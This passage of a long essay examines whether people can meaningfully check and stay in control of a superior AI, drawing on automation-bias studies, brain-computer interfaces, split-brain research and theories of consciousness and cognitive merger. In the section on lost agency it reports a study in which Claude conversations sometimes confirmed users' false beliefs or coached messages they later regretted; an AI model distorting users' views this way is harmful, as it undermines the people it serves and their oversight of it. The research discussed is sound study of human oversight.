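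The puzzle experiments suggest that ordinary checkers have a higher threshold. In the first experiment, people rejected 20.2 per cent of the wrong answers they received and 7.3 per cent of the right ones. Even if they had corrected every wrong answer they rejected, their checking would have helped only if the chatbot was wrong more than about 27 per cent of the time. For the people who received rewards and feedback, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 16 per cent. These thresholds are rough, since people might reject fewer answers from a chatbot they knew to be reliable.

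A superior AI is harder to check usefully because its errors are rarer and harder to spot. People may also be less attentive when the AI is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess job applications with AI advice. Recruiters with a high-quality AI put in less effort and were less accurate than those with a lower-quality one.

This calculation treats every error as equally bad. If the AI is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the scientist prevents 8 errors but spoils about 29 good answers. Her check is therefore worth having if approving a bad answer does at least 3.7 times as much harm as overturning a good one. That could easily be true of an electrolyte, because a battery fire can kill someone, while a wrongly rejected compound may mean only a few more weeks of work.

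A veto may also be worth keeping for reasons other than accuracy. When the scientist chooses between a lower price and a longer battery life, she is setting a goal rather than estimating something the AI already knows. Her veto also lets her stop the work if her aims change or if the company replaces the model. If an update raised the AI's error rate from 2 to 20 per cent, the rate would be well above the point at which her check starts to help, but a laboratory that had abolished the check might not notice the increase.

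### What keeps people critical

People check more when checking is easier than doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's advice. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a wrong answer easier to spot, but not when following them took as much work as solving the maze. By the same reasoning, the scientist is more likely to check a freezing point she can test in an afternoon than forty pages of calculations.

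Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, tested designs that did this, such as requiring people to decide for themselves first or wait for the AI's suggestion. Among the 199 participants, those who used these designs followed fewer of the AI's mistakes than those who received its suggestion with an explanation. But participants tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company that wants satisfied users may have little reason to adopt them.

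Expertise also helps people resist bad advice, but only partly. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), showed 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were right, the radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time, whatever their experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 46 per cent.

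Training people to use AI may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors who had each taken a 20-hour course on AI. Doctors whose AI advice included some deliberate errors scored about 14 points lower than those whose advice had none.

A well-designed division of labour can do better. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women, an AI assessed the risk in each scan to decide whether one or two radiologists should read it, and marked suspicious areas. Kristina Lång and her colleagues reported in 2025 that this arrangement found 29 per cent more cancers than the usual two readers and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it does not show how much the radiologists improved on the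 AI's work.

Software development provides evidence from everyday work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, and concluded that parts of the work were becoming automated but humans remained involved. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that AI completed 91.3 per cent of code changes inside Google DeepMind as of September, but that about 88 per cent of proposed changes needed a human to steer the work or contribute to it. The other 11.9 per cent counted as fully autonomous, meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction.

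This is good evidence that capable AI hasn't yet reduced programmers to approving finished work. They can redirect the AI while it is working, whereas the scientist can do this only through the questions the AI chooses to ask. But the figure counts rounds of instruction and doesn't measure the quality of the engineers' judgement. An engineer who typed "carry on" three times could count as having steered a change. If another engineer found a serious flaw in a change and pointed it out in a single reply, that change might still be counted as autonomous. The figure also doesn't show how much worse the code would have been without the engineers.

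The share may also fall. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, meaning that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors. This is compatible with the September figure of about 88 per cent, since AI can help a great deal while people still direct it.

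### Whether unaided skill declines

People who rely on an AI for years may become worse at checking it. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of 19 experienced doctors whose hospitals had introduced AI assistance. In procedures without the AI, their detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The doctors may have lost skill, but the study can't establish this, because the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection and two related measures didn't fall significantly.

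Research on pilots suggests that automation left their manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Checking an AI requires skills much closer to these than to manual flying.

Older technologies give grounds for optimism. Two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. A review of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, found that people who used everyday technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though that may be partly because people with healthier minds find technology easier to use. Calculators also leave students to decide what to calculate, whereas a language model can decide that for them. Margondai and colleagues leave open whether this difference will cause a lasting loss of skill.

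People can lose a skill without losing agency. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. *Position* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) similarly argues that the danger is unstructured delegation, in which an AI takes over evaluation as well as routine work and nobody limits what it decides. The scientist could safely forget how to calculate a density, but if she lost her sense of when a result looks suspicious, she would have trouble using her veto even when nothing prevented her.

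### Lost agency or reasonable trust

Some people regret what they let an AI do for them. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user on a four-level scale, and in a test more than 95 per cent of their ratings were within one level of a human's. Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

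The ratings concern false beliefs, borrowed moral judgements and personal decisions, which an unchecked line of code seldom involves, so the low rate for software doesn't show that programmers check Claude's work more carefully. In about 50 conversations, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and they often regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me". Such regret is good evidence that something went wrong, but most of the people who acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed expressed none. Users also gave above-average ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

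A high rate of acceptance also doesn't show that a person has lost her agency. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible, since deferring to a statistically better system may give the best results. Two scientists might each approve a hundred good electrolytes in a row, even though one would have rejected a bad one and the other would have approved anything. Their records would be identical, so only a test of what each would have done with a bad electrolyte could distinguish them.

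Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring how far people's answers depart from an AI's suggestions under matched conditions. Alone, this would score someone who disagreed at random higher than someone who agreed with the AI because it was right. A better measure is how much more often people reject wrong answers than right ones. In the third puzzle experiment, that gap was about 8 points without rewards and feedback and about 35 points with them. People in the second group were clearly using their judgement, although they still followed most of the wrong answers.

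A laboratory could test the scientist similarly by occasionally slipping a compound with a known flaw into the AI's results. This test is weaker with a superior AI, because the flaws that matter most may be invisible to anyone at her level. The laboratory should also test how she responds to evidence about the AI. It could tell her that the AI had been wrong about three other compounds, or that its developer had just retrained it. If her trust is reasonable, she should then check more or ask for an independent test, whereas carrying on exactly as before would mean that she is no longer judging the source either.

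Testing whether she has kept her own aims requires a different method, because there may be no wrong answer to plant. She could write down how she ranks price, battery life and toxicity before the session. If her ranking changed during the session, she could then learn how the AI had chosen its questions and what it had left out. If she had changed her mind for good reasons, she should still endorse the new ranking after learning this. If she would take it back, as the diner might take back his wine order on learning that the makers had paid for the suggestion, then the AI had changed her aims in a way she didn't accept, even if she had checked every number in the chemistry.

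## What brain implants and joined brains show about agency and the self

Those tests would all take place at a terminal. Far fewer people have lived with a machine connected to their brain, and none of those machines has been a superior AI. But some users have described how the connection affected their sense of control and of who they were, and one believed she had merged with her device.

### A red light before a seizure

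As an adult, Rita Leggett had an epileptic seizure about once a week, without warning. In 2010, a surgeon in Melbourne gave her an experimental implant that predicted seizures. "We became one," she says in Christine Kenneally's New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021).

Sixteen electrodes on the surface of her brain recorded its activity, and a transmitter in her chest sent the recordings to a unit on her belt. Researchers tuned the software to the patterns that came before her seizures. When it predicted one, the unit showed a red light, and she had about fifteen minutes to take medication and get somewhere safe.

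So the implant read from Leggett's brain but didn't write to it, and each warning reached her through her eyes. The system was version B in one direction and version A in the other, which makes it hard to draw a sharp line between the two. The red light also gave her at most one bit of information, on or off, minutes before she needed it. Musk's "I got it" seemed to require a fast, wide connection, but Leggett felt at one with a machine through a slow, narrow one. The surgery did matter, because the implant detected a coming seizure that she was unaware of and so could never have typed.

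For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the fifteen people who received the implant. Four said it gave them more confidence or control. The sixth patient, whose words closely match Leggett's, said "it was me, it became me". Another ignored the warnings, and a third felt she had no control because the unit was "always beeping and always red".

Hannah Galvin told Kenneally a similar story. Her device accurately detected as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day that neither she nor her doctors had known about. She felt there was someone else in her head, became depressed, and was relieved when the device came out. So accuracy isn't enough to make a person feel merged. The difference may be that Leggett could use her warnings to prevent a seizure, whereas Galvin could do little with a hundred a day. Gilbert and his co-authors also suggest that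 the warnings can clash with a patient's self-image if she has never thought of herself as epileptic. Six interviews can't establish which explanation is right.

Leggett trusted the device much as Otto trusted his notebook. She took her medication whenever the red light came on, and then she didn't have a seizure. A false alarm would have looked the same to her as a correct warning, so she couldn't have checked individual warnings.

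In 2013 the company that made the implant ran out of money. Surgeons had to remove the device because nobody would be able to help if a battery or wire failed. Leggett wept when she talked about the removal more than six years later. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), which draws on interviews with one participant over six years, reports lasting trauma after the removal and treats the removal as a possible violation of the patient's rights.

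Her case shows the difference between feeling merged with a device, being one subject with it, and having control, which people who talk about merging tend to confuse. She felt merged with the device, but it doesn't follow that they were one subject, since there is no reason to think that a seizure predictor had any experiences for hers to join. She had far more control over her daily life, but none over whether she could keep the device.

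Frederic Gilbert believes that a new person emerged when Leggett and the device began to work together. But anyone who stopped having weekly seizures might become bolder and calmer, and feel like a different person. A drug that worked as well might have changed Leggett just as much, and few people would say that taking a drug means merging with it.

### Stimulation that changes the person

The seizure device gave Leggett information and left her to decide what to do. Deep brain stimulation instead acts on the brain directly, without giving the patient a message she could accept or reject. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, usually to treat Parkinson's disease, and the electrodes deliver pulses that reduce tremor and stiffness.

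Most patients benefit from deep brain stimulation, but some feel estranged from themselves. Kenneally describes a French study from 2006 in which 65 per cent of patients had a marriage or relationship break down within two years of the operation, and 64 per cent wanted to leave their careers. One patient felt like an electronic doll. We can't tell from these figures how much of the trouble the stimulation caused, because a serious illness and its sudden relief can each strain a marriage. In *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) name the lack of randomised trials as a general weakness of this research.

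Estrangement is sometimes welcome. For *I Miss Being Me*, Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 patients with Parkinson's disease and distinguished two kinds of estrangement. As *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* explains, patients with deteriorative estrangement feel they have become less than they were and are powerless to stop it. Those with restorative estrangement feel the treatment has given them back a self the disease had taken. In both cases the patient's character has changed without her choosing it, so the difference depends partly on who she thought she was before.

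A later study, *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024), looked at the traits that patients were most afraid of losing. The 49 patients rated themselves as showing these traits more strongly after the operation than before. This is reassuring, particularly since their carers' ratings of them also rose.

Patients and their families don't always agree, though. *Becoming more oneself?* describes a study by Pham and colleagues, who tested 40 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and three months after it. Close relatives reported that the patients thought less about consequences before acting, but the patients rated themselves as unchanged. The relatives may have been wrong, but a person who reflects less might also be less likely to notice the change. The scientist's own statement that her judgement is intact would therefore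 be weaker evidence than the same statement from a colleague who had known her for years.

Newer stimulators adjust themselves. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* asks who is in control if a system continuously reads a person's mood and changes the stimulation in response. For tremor, the answer is fairly easy because the patient wants his hand to stop shaking and can see whether it has. Mood is harder because the stimulation may alter the feelings he would use to judge it. If the device made him content with whatever it did, his contentment would no longer show that it was doing what he wanted.

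### Feeling in control of a cursor

Psychologists call the feeling of causing one's own actions the sense of agency. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) tested how accurate this feeling is when a BCI carries out the action. Fifteen volunteers wore electrodes on their scalps and imagined clasping their left or right hand to move a cursor in that direction. The researchers secretly delayed the cursor, reversed it, or made it move at random. After each attempt, the volunteers said whether they had felt they were controlling it.

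| What the cursor did | How often people felt in control (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Followed the decoded brain activity at once | 84 |
| Followed it 3.75 seconds late | 58 |
| Moved the opposite way | 20 to 34, depending on the delay |
| Moved at random | 39 |

The last row averages results from people who differed widely. Some rarely felt in control of the random cursor, while others often did, even though their thoughts had no effect on it.

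The researchers compared the feeling with how often the cursor moved in the direction the volunteer had been told to move it, and with how often the software had read the volunteer's brain correctly. Only the cursor's direction mattered much. Once they had allowed for it, the accuracy of the reading explained 0.07 per cent of the remaining variation in the feeling. If the software misread someone and the reversal happened to send the cursor the right way, the person tended to take the credit.

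These volunteers were beginners with an unreliable device, and they couldn't feel anything move. Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, studied an expert user, a man paralysed in all four limbs who had an implant in the part of his brain that controls hand movements. When he tried to move his hand, software decoded the attempt and electrical stimulation of his muscles moved the hand. He also saw a virtual hand. He almost always said that he had made the movement when the real and virtual hands both did what the software had decoded, and that he hadn't when both did the opposite.

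When the two hands disagreed, his answers were much less predictable and depended partly on the timing of a brain rhythm of about eight cycles a second, roughly a quarter of a second before the movement. Nobody has shown that this rhythm produces the feeling of agency. If it does, an implant that could write to that area might make a person feel that she had done something the machine did.

Even without such an implant, designers can increase the feeling of agency by adding false successes. *Mine Works Better*, which studies BCIs in virtual reality, summarises earlier experiments that did this. In one, users gave an average agency rating of 3.1 out of 7 when a robot responded 80 per cent of the time, and 4.6 when false successes raised this to 90 per cent. In another, feedback that overstated users' performance helped those who had been doing badly but made the better users perform worse.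 A company that designed its implant to make people feel in control could therefore make some of them less able to control it.

Users don't always credit themselves with the result. All seven participants in *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* (2025) felt they had only partial or low control over a cheap headset. One said, "I'm just not sure if sometimes the computer didn't do it." That doubt becomes more reasonable as the computer does more of the work.

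### When an AI finishes the movement or the sentence

Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), have built a BCI in which the computer is designed to do part of the job. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a system that reads brain activity from the scalp while an AI "copilot" infers the user's goal and helps to move a cursor or a robotic arm. Science Media Centre Spain explains that the movement of someone reaching for a glass of water is fairly predictable once the goal is known. The copilot's main task is therefore to identify the goal, using earlier movements and the surroundings as clues.

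According to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, the copilot made healthy users 2.1 times as fast at hitting targets with the cursor, and a paralysed participant 3.9 times as fast. The paralysed participant also succeeded 93 per cent of the time at a robotic-arm task that they could not complete without the copilot.

In this design the AI corrects the person by adjusting a noisy estimate of the intended movement to fit the goal it has inferred. We can't tell from the success rate how often the copilot guessed wrong and the user had to correct it. Choosing which of four blocks to pick up takes only two bits of information, and the copilot could supply nearly everything else. The user would still have made the most important choice, provided the copilot waited for it. But if the copilot had learned that he usually took the red block first, it might start moving towards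 that block before he had decided. If he then went along with it, the cursor experiments suggest that he might well feel he had chosen it. To find out whether he had, researchers would have to see what the arm did when he changed his mind halfway through the movement.

Speech implants have more layers of correction. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024) describes one from the University of California, Davis, for a man with ALS. Electrodes record from an area of his brain that controls speech, and software predicts a speech sound every 80 milliseconds. Language models correct this output by turning the string of sounds into likely words, which he can see on a screen as he tries to speak. At the end of the sentence, a synthetic voice modelled on his own reads it out. As with Leggett, an implant carries signals out of his brain, and information comes back to him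 through a display.

He has since used such a system at home without researchers. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) reports more than 3,800 hours of use over 19 months, in which he spoke more than 183,000 sentences and kept a full-time job. In *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, Constantin (2026) reports that the system reached 99 per cent accuracy at 56 words a minute in controlled tests, and puts the man's total at two million words. That is about 11 words a sentence. If the system also got one word in a hundred wrong at home, and the errors fell at random, about one sentence in ten would contain a mistake.

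Only he could recognise some of those mistakes. A decoder alone would produce gibberish when it went wrong, which any listener would notice. A language model tends to replace the gibberish with an ordinary word, so the sentence may sound sensible and still not be what he meant. In a laboratory test the researchers know the right words because they chose them, but in a real conversation only the speaker knows, so nobody else can fully measure how accurate such a system is in ordinary life. This is why it matters that Paradromics announced in September 2026 that its first participant had moved from copying set sentences to choosing her own words, including on a phone call with her grandchildren.

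An implant can also give a user and her machine deeper access to each other while still letting her decide when the machine uses that access. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a Stanford implant that decodes silent inner speech but starts only when the user thinks of the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang".

### Simulating an AI that writes to the brain

None of these copilots writes its suggestions into the brain. An MIT Media Lab project, *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tries to simulate what would happen if one did. A language model stands in for the person, and a second system, the "AI-Symbiont", reads and changes the model's internal activity while the model runs.

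It does this by activation steering. Researchers typically run a model on two contrasting sets of examples, such as careful and careless answers, and record its internal activity on each set. Subtracting the average for careless answers from the average for careful ones gives a direction, *v*. They can then replace the model's activity at a given moment, *h*, with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. A positive *α* pushes the model towards careful answers, and a negative one away from them.

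Steering that suited the task improved the model's performance, but steering that didn't suit it reduced performance by a larger amount. According to the project, badly aimed brain stimulation might therefore do more harm than well-aimed stimulation does good.

The asymmetry may just reflect the model's starting score. If a model already gets 90 per cent of questions right, steering can add at most 10 points but can remove up to 90. The project's public summary gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how large the difference was. A brain might also resist or adapt to interference in ways that a fixed model can't.

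The simulation is still a cheap and harmless way to compare designs. Researchers could test whether the steered model can detect the interference, or whether a limit on *α* prevents most of the damage. They could also give the same model misleading text instead of steering it, to compare version A fairly with an implant that writes to the brain. But no such result could show that a person would feel merged, or that she and the AI would be one subject, unless the model standing in for her was a subject with feelings to report.

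### One brain, perhaps two minds

Surgeons have occasionally done the reverse of joining two minds by cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. The operation was meant to stop severe seizures from spreading. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues began testing patients who had had the operation.

The left half of the brain usually controls speech and the right hand, and receives what the eyes see on the right. The right half controls the left hand and receives what the eyes see on the left. If "key" flashes on the left of a screen and "ring" on the right, a split-brain patient will typically say he saw "ring" while his left hand picks out a key. Yet outside the laboratory such patients mostly behave like anyone else and don't usually report feeling divided.

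Philosophers and scientists have drawn very different conclusions about how many minds these patients have:

- Sperry thought that each half had a conscious mind of its own.
- Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that no whole number of minds fits the evidence.
- Tim Bayne has proposed that there is a single stream of consciousness, which switches between the two halves.
- Elizabeth Schechter holds that there are two minds but only one person.

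Yair Pinto and colleagues reopened the dispute in 2017 with a study of two patients who could report objects anywhere in their field of view, in words or with either hand, but couldn't compare an object on the left with one on the right. They concluded that the patients had divided perception but a single consciousness. Others think the remaining connections between the halves of the brain, or hints passed from one half to the other, could explain the result.

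Those hints bear on versions A and B. In *The Split Brain in Man* (1967), Gazzaniga described showing a red or green light to only the right half of a patient's brain and asking him to name the colour. The left half, which controlled speech, had to guess. When it guessed wrong, the right half heard the mistake and made the patient frown and shake his head. The left half noticed this and changed its answer. The two halves had used the ears and face to exchange one bit that an intact corpus callosum would have carried inside the skull.

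If Sperry was right, the two halves of the patient's brain could communicate through the senses, as the scientist and her AI do in version A, and still be two minds, though an internal connection had once made them one. This is probably the best evidence from real brains that the kind of connection matters, but the two connections also differ enormously in how much information they carry. The equivalent of version B would be to cut the corpus callosum and put back a single wire that carried only an occasional yes or no. Nobody has done this, and it seems unlikely that it would restore one mind.

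Split-brain patients also show that a person's own account of a choice can be weak evidence of where the choice came from. In a test by Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux, the left half of a patient's brain saw a chicken's claw and the right half saw a snowy scene. He pointed to a picture of a chicken with his right hand and to one of a shovel with his left. Asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half, which was doing the talking, had not seen the snow, but it immediately explained the choice as its own. A scientist with an implant might just as sincerely explain an AI's choices as her own.

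### Two brains with a connection between them

*BrainNet* (2019), by Linxing Jiang and colleagues, came close to version B, with people in place of the AI. Two people watched a game like Tetris and decided whether a falling block should rotate. Electrodes on their scalps picked up their decisions. A third person then received each decision through a magnetic coil over the visual part of her brain, seeing a flash of light if the answer was yes and no flash if it was no. She couldn't see where the block had to fit, so she relied on their answers when deciding whether to rotate it. Five groups of three made the right choice about 81 per cent of the time.

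The messages bypassed the third person's eyes and ears, but they were still messages. When the researchers corrupted one sender's signals, she learned to rely more on the other sender. She treated the flashes as reports from two sources, one less reliable than the other, and nobody would say that the three had become one mind.

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, have a much richer connection. Their heads are joined, and a bridge of tissue links their thalami, the structures deep in the brain that relay most sensory information. Their family and journalists report that one twin, with her own eyes covered, can tell what the other is looking at, that one can taste what the other is eating, and that each can move some of the other's limbs. The twins have said they can talk to each other in their heads. Researchers have published few controlled tests, so nobody knows exactly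 how much passes between them.

Even so, they have different characters and preferences, argue with each other, and each call themselves "I". If the reports are accurate, a direct connection between brains can carry sensations and perhaps thoughts without turning two people into one. The philosopher Tom Cochrane argues in *A case of shared consciousness* (2021) that they probably share some experiences, so that a single taste may belong to both of them. On this view, two subjects can overlap. But one mouthful of food may instead cause two separate, similar tastes, and no known test would distinguish these possibilities.

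The twins suggest that surgery alone would not produce a merger. Their brains have been connected since before birth, and they are both human and had the same upbringing, yet they are still two people. An adult who received an implant linked to an AI would start with far less in common with the AI.

### When two systems would become one consciousness

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi began to develop in the early 2000s, gives an unusually definite answer to when this would change. It uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how far a system's parts affect one another as a whole. To find Φ, one imagines cutting the system in two in every possible way and looks for the cut that makes the least difference. Φ is high if even that cut would make a large difference, and zero if it would make none. According to the theory, when several overlapping systems could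 be conscious, only the one with the highest Φ is.

Suppose that two brains each have a Φ of 100, in made-up units. If surgeons join them with a few fibres, the least damaging cut through the pair runs across those fibres and destroys very little, so the pair might have a Φ of only 2. Each brain's Φ is higher than the pair's, so according to the theory there are two consciousnesses. There are still two as the surgeons add more fibres and the pair's Φ rises to 50 and then 99. (The new fibres would also affect each brain's own Φ, which this example ignores.) When the pair's Φ reaches 101, it exceeds each brain's, and the theory implies that the two consciousnesses cease to exist and a single one replaces them. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, who supports the theory, describes a merger like this in *The Feeling of Life Itself* (2019).

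On this theory, a terminal could never join the scientist to her AI. The two affect each other, but cutting the connection would leave almost all the workings of her brain unchanged, so her brain alone would always have a far higher Φ than the pair. A bigger screen wouldn't help, because it would only strengthen the connection from the AI to her, and the connection has to be strong in both directions.

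An implant could in principle have enough connections, but it probably wouldn't merge the scientist with the AI either if the AI ran on an ordinary digital computer. The theory applies to the physical machine, not the program. Each transistor in an ordinary chip affects only a few others at a time, and the machine breaks up into many small pieces with very low Φ. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Graham Findlay and colleagues, 2024) works through a small example. The implant would therefore connect her brain to many such pieces, however intelligent the program. The same AI on a different kind of chip, with dense physical feedback between its parts, might be able to merge with her.

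Nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain because there are far too many possible cuts, so nobody could tell when the scientist was approaching the threshold. The theory is also very controversial, and more than a hundred researchers signed a 2023 open letter calling it pseudoscience.

Its best-known rival, psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that memory, speech, planning and other processes can use it at once. A typical brain has one such workspace, and different pieces of information compete to enter it. In 2025 a group that included supporters of both theories published a test with 256 participants in *Nature*, and the results contradicted some of each theory's predictions.

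This theory defines a workspace by what it does, so one could include digital chips or light passing through the air. The scientist and her AI would be one subject if a single workspace served them both. Her worry about toxicity would have to become available to the AI's processes as soon as it became available to her own memory and speech, and the AI's findings would have to compete for her attention on the same terms as her own thoughts. Neither version comes close, since each involves only twenty answers and one result. An implant that carried much more information might create such a workspace. A very unusual terminal might too, though it is hard to imagine anyone reading fast enough.

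According to higher-order theories, which are also functionalist, a mental state is conscious when a person represents herself as being in it. These theories explain what makes a person's state conscious, so a defender of merger can't use them to show that an AI's thoughts become a user's own when she feels that they are. A person can represent herself as having reasoned something out when she hasn't, as the patient with the shovel did.

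On most functionalist views, merging need not happen at an exact moment. Two workspaces could gradually share more information, and for a long time there might be no fact about whether they were one or two. Integrated information theory doesn't allow this middle ground. The kind of merger it describes would also be an odd thing to want, because the new subject would never have been either of the old ones and so might have no sense of having merged.

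## What a functional criterion of merger would have to show

Anyone who thinks merging can happen by degrees still needs a way to tell whether it has begun. A functionalist's criterion can't mention skin, skull or material, because functionalists think only the roles of the parts matter. Critics could accept this condition too, since both sides of the debate about extended minds want a way to find the mind's boundary that doesn't depend on the skin and skull, as Gillett, Whyte and colleagues (2022) point out in *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion*.

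The criterion also has to get the easy cases right. It should count the two halves of a normal brain as one thinker, and two people in conversation as two, even if they finish each other's sentences. It should also distinguish the AI becoming part of the scientist's thinking from her becoming part of the AI's. In the first case her own thinking has grown, but in the second her aims may hardly matter any more.

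### Changing the part and changing the whole

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for whether something is a working part of a mechanism, and David Kaplan applied it to the extended mind. An experimenter interferes with the suspected part to see whether the mechanism's overall activity changes, then changes the activity to see whether the part does. If both happen, the two are mutually manipulable, and the part counts as a component if it also lies within the activity.

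Kaplan's main example, which Krickel discusses in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, is an experiment in which people copy a pattern of coloured blocks. They keep glancing back at the pattern instead of memorising it. Giving them this task changes their eye movements, and the copying becomes much slower when they have to keep their gaze fixed, so the eye movements meet the criterion. Gravity doesn't meet it, because changing the copying has no effect on gravity.

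The AI passes the test in both versions of the scientist's session. Interfering with the AI makes the electrolyte design worse, and if the scientist brings it a different problem, it does different work. The test also gives a sensible result for an AI that ignores her. Changing her answers would then change nothing, so she wouldn't be a component of the search.

Unfortunately, people in conversation also pass the mutual manipulability test. Suppose a woman plans a holiday by talking it over with a friend. If the friend falls silent, the planning changes, and if the woman starts planning a wedding instead, the friend starts thinking about weddings. *Extended spider cognition* uses the test to argue that a web can be part of a spider's cognition, because the web and the spider's cognitive state each change when the other does. The same reasoning would make the friend part of the woman's cognition.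 *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* treats mutual manipulability as a case of continuous reciprocal causation, in which two things keep affecting each other. Requiring continuous influence might exclude the scientist, who answers only twenty times, but a lively conversation would clearly meet the requirement.

The requirement that a component lie within the activity is meant to prevent such results. In Krickel's example, being tired makes people sleep and sleeping makes them less tired, but neither is a component of the other. To apply the requirement to the friend, though, we would already have to know whether the planning takes place in one person or two. Krickel replies that assuming something lies within an activity is harmless, since many such things aren't components. A mouse's stomach, for example, goes wherever the mouse does but doesn't help it find its way through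 a maze. That is true of the stomach, but the friend also passes the other half of the test.

Krickel's own objection is that arms pass too, and nobody thinks that moving blocks by hand shows the mind extends beyond the brain. Krickel would therefore count a component as cognitive only if it isn't specific to a particular behaviour. Arms would presumably fail, because someone who remembered the pattern could describe it aloud instead of moving the blocks. An AI that helped the scientist with everything might pass, but so might a friend who gave the same help.

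Gillett and colleagues defend a more precise version of the test. They treat an activity as something with a characteristic input and output, and a component as something on the causal path between them. They regard passing the test as sufficient evidence that something is a component, but don't claim that every component must pass it. One of their examples is a fish that swims more efficiently by using the whirls its tail makes in the water. Swimming produces the whirls and the whirls affect the swimming, so the whirls are part of the mechanism that propels the fish.

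On this version, the same session counts as a merger in either direction, depending on where the activity is taken to start and end. If it starts with the scientist's wish for a better battery and ends with her approval, the AI is on the path and is therefore a component of her activity. If it starts when the AI receives the problem and ends when it names a compound, her answers are on the path, which makes her a component of the AI's activity.

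*How to determine the boundaries of the mind* makes a rival proposal based on Markov blankets. A system's Markov blanket is the set of states that separates it statistically from everything else, so someone who knew those states would learn nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. The paper treats perception and action as the mind's blanket, and accepts that minds can have several nested boundaries. We could therefore draw one blanket around the scientist, another around the AI and a third around the pair, but we would still have to decide which of them is the thinker.

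### The mouse that stopped working

Another possible criterion is how closely the parts of a system work together. In a component-dominant system, each part has a fixed job, like a station on an assembly line. In an interaction-dominant system, the parts keep changing one another's behaviour, so studying one part alone can't show what it contributes. If a person and a tool formed an interaction-dominant system, that would be a functional reason to count them as one.

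Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010), in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, looked for such a system in six students playing a simple computer game. The students used a mouse to herd a dot that moved away from the pointer, trying to keep it in the middle of the screen. About half a minute into each game, the pointer moved erratically for three seconds and then worked normally again.

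The researchers recorded each student's hand movements and measured how far small fluctuations depended on earlier ones. They took a running total of the hand's accelerations, cut it into blocks of *n* measurements, removed the straight-line trend from each block, and calculated the typical size of what was left. This size grows roughly as *n* to the power α. If the fluctuations are independent of one another, α is 0.5, and the size doubles when the blocks are four times as long. If α is 1, a pattern known as pink noise, the size quadruples, because what the hand does now is still related to what it did much earlier.

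While the mouse worked, α was clearly above 0.5. During the malfunction it fell until it was barely distinguishable from 0.5, and afterwards it recovered. In a second experiment, nine people counted backwards in threes as they played, and they counted more slowly while the mouse was misbehaving. Dotov and colleagues conclude that the mouse had been part of a single system with the player and then became a problem for the player to solve. A functional criterion of merger should be able to detect this kind of change in the mouse's function, which occurred even though the player's hand never left the mouse.

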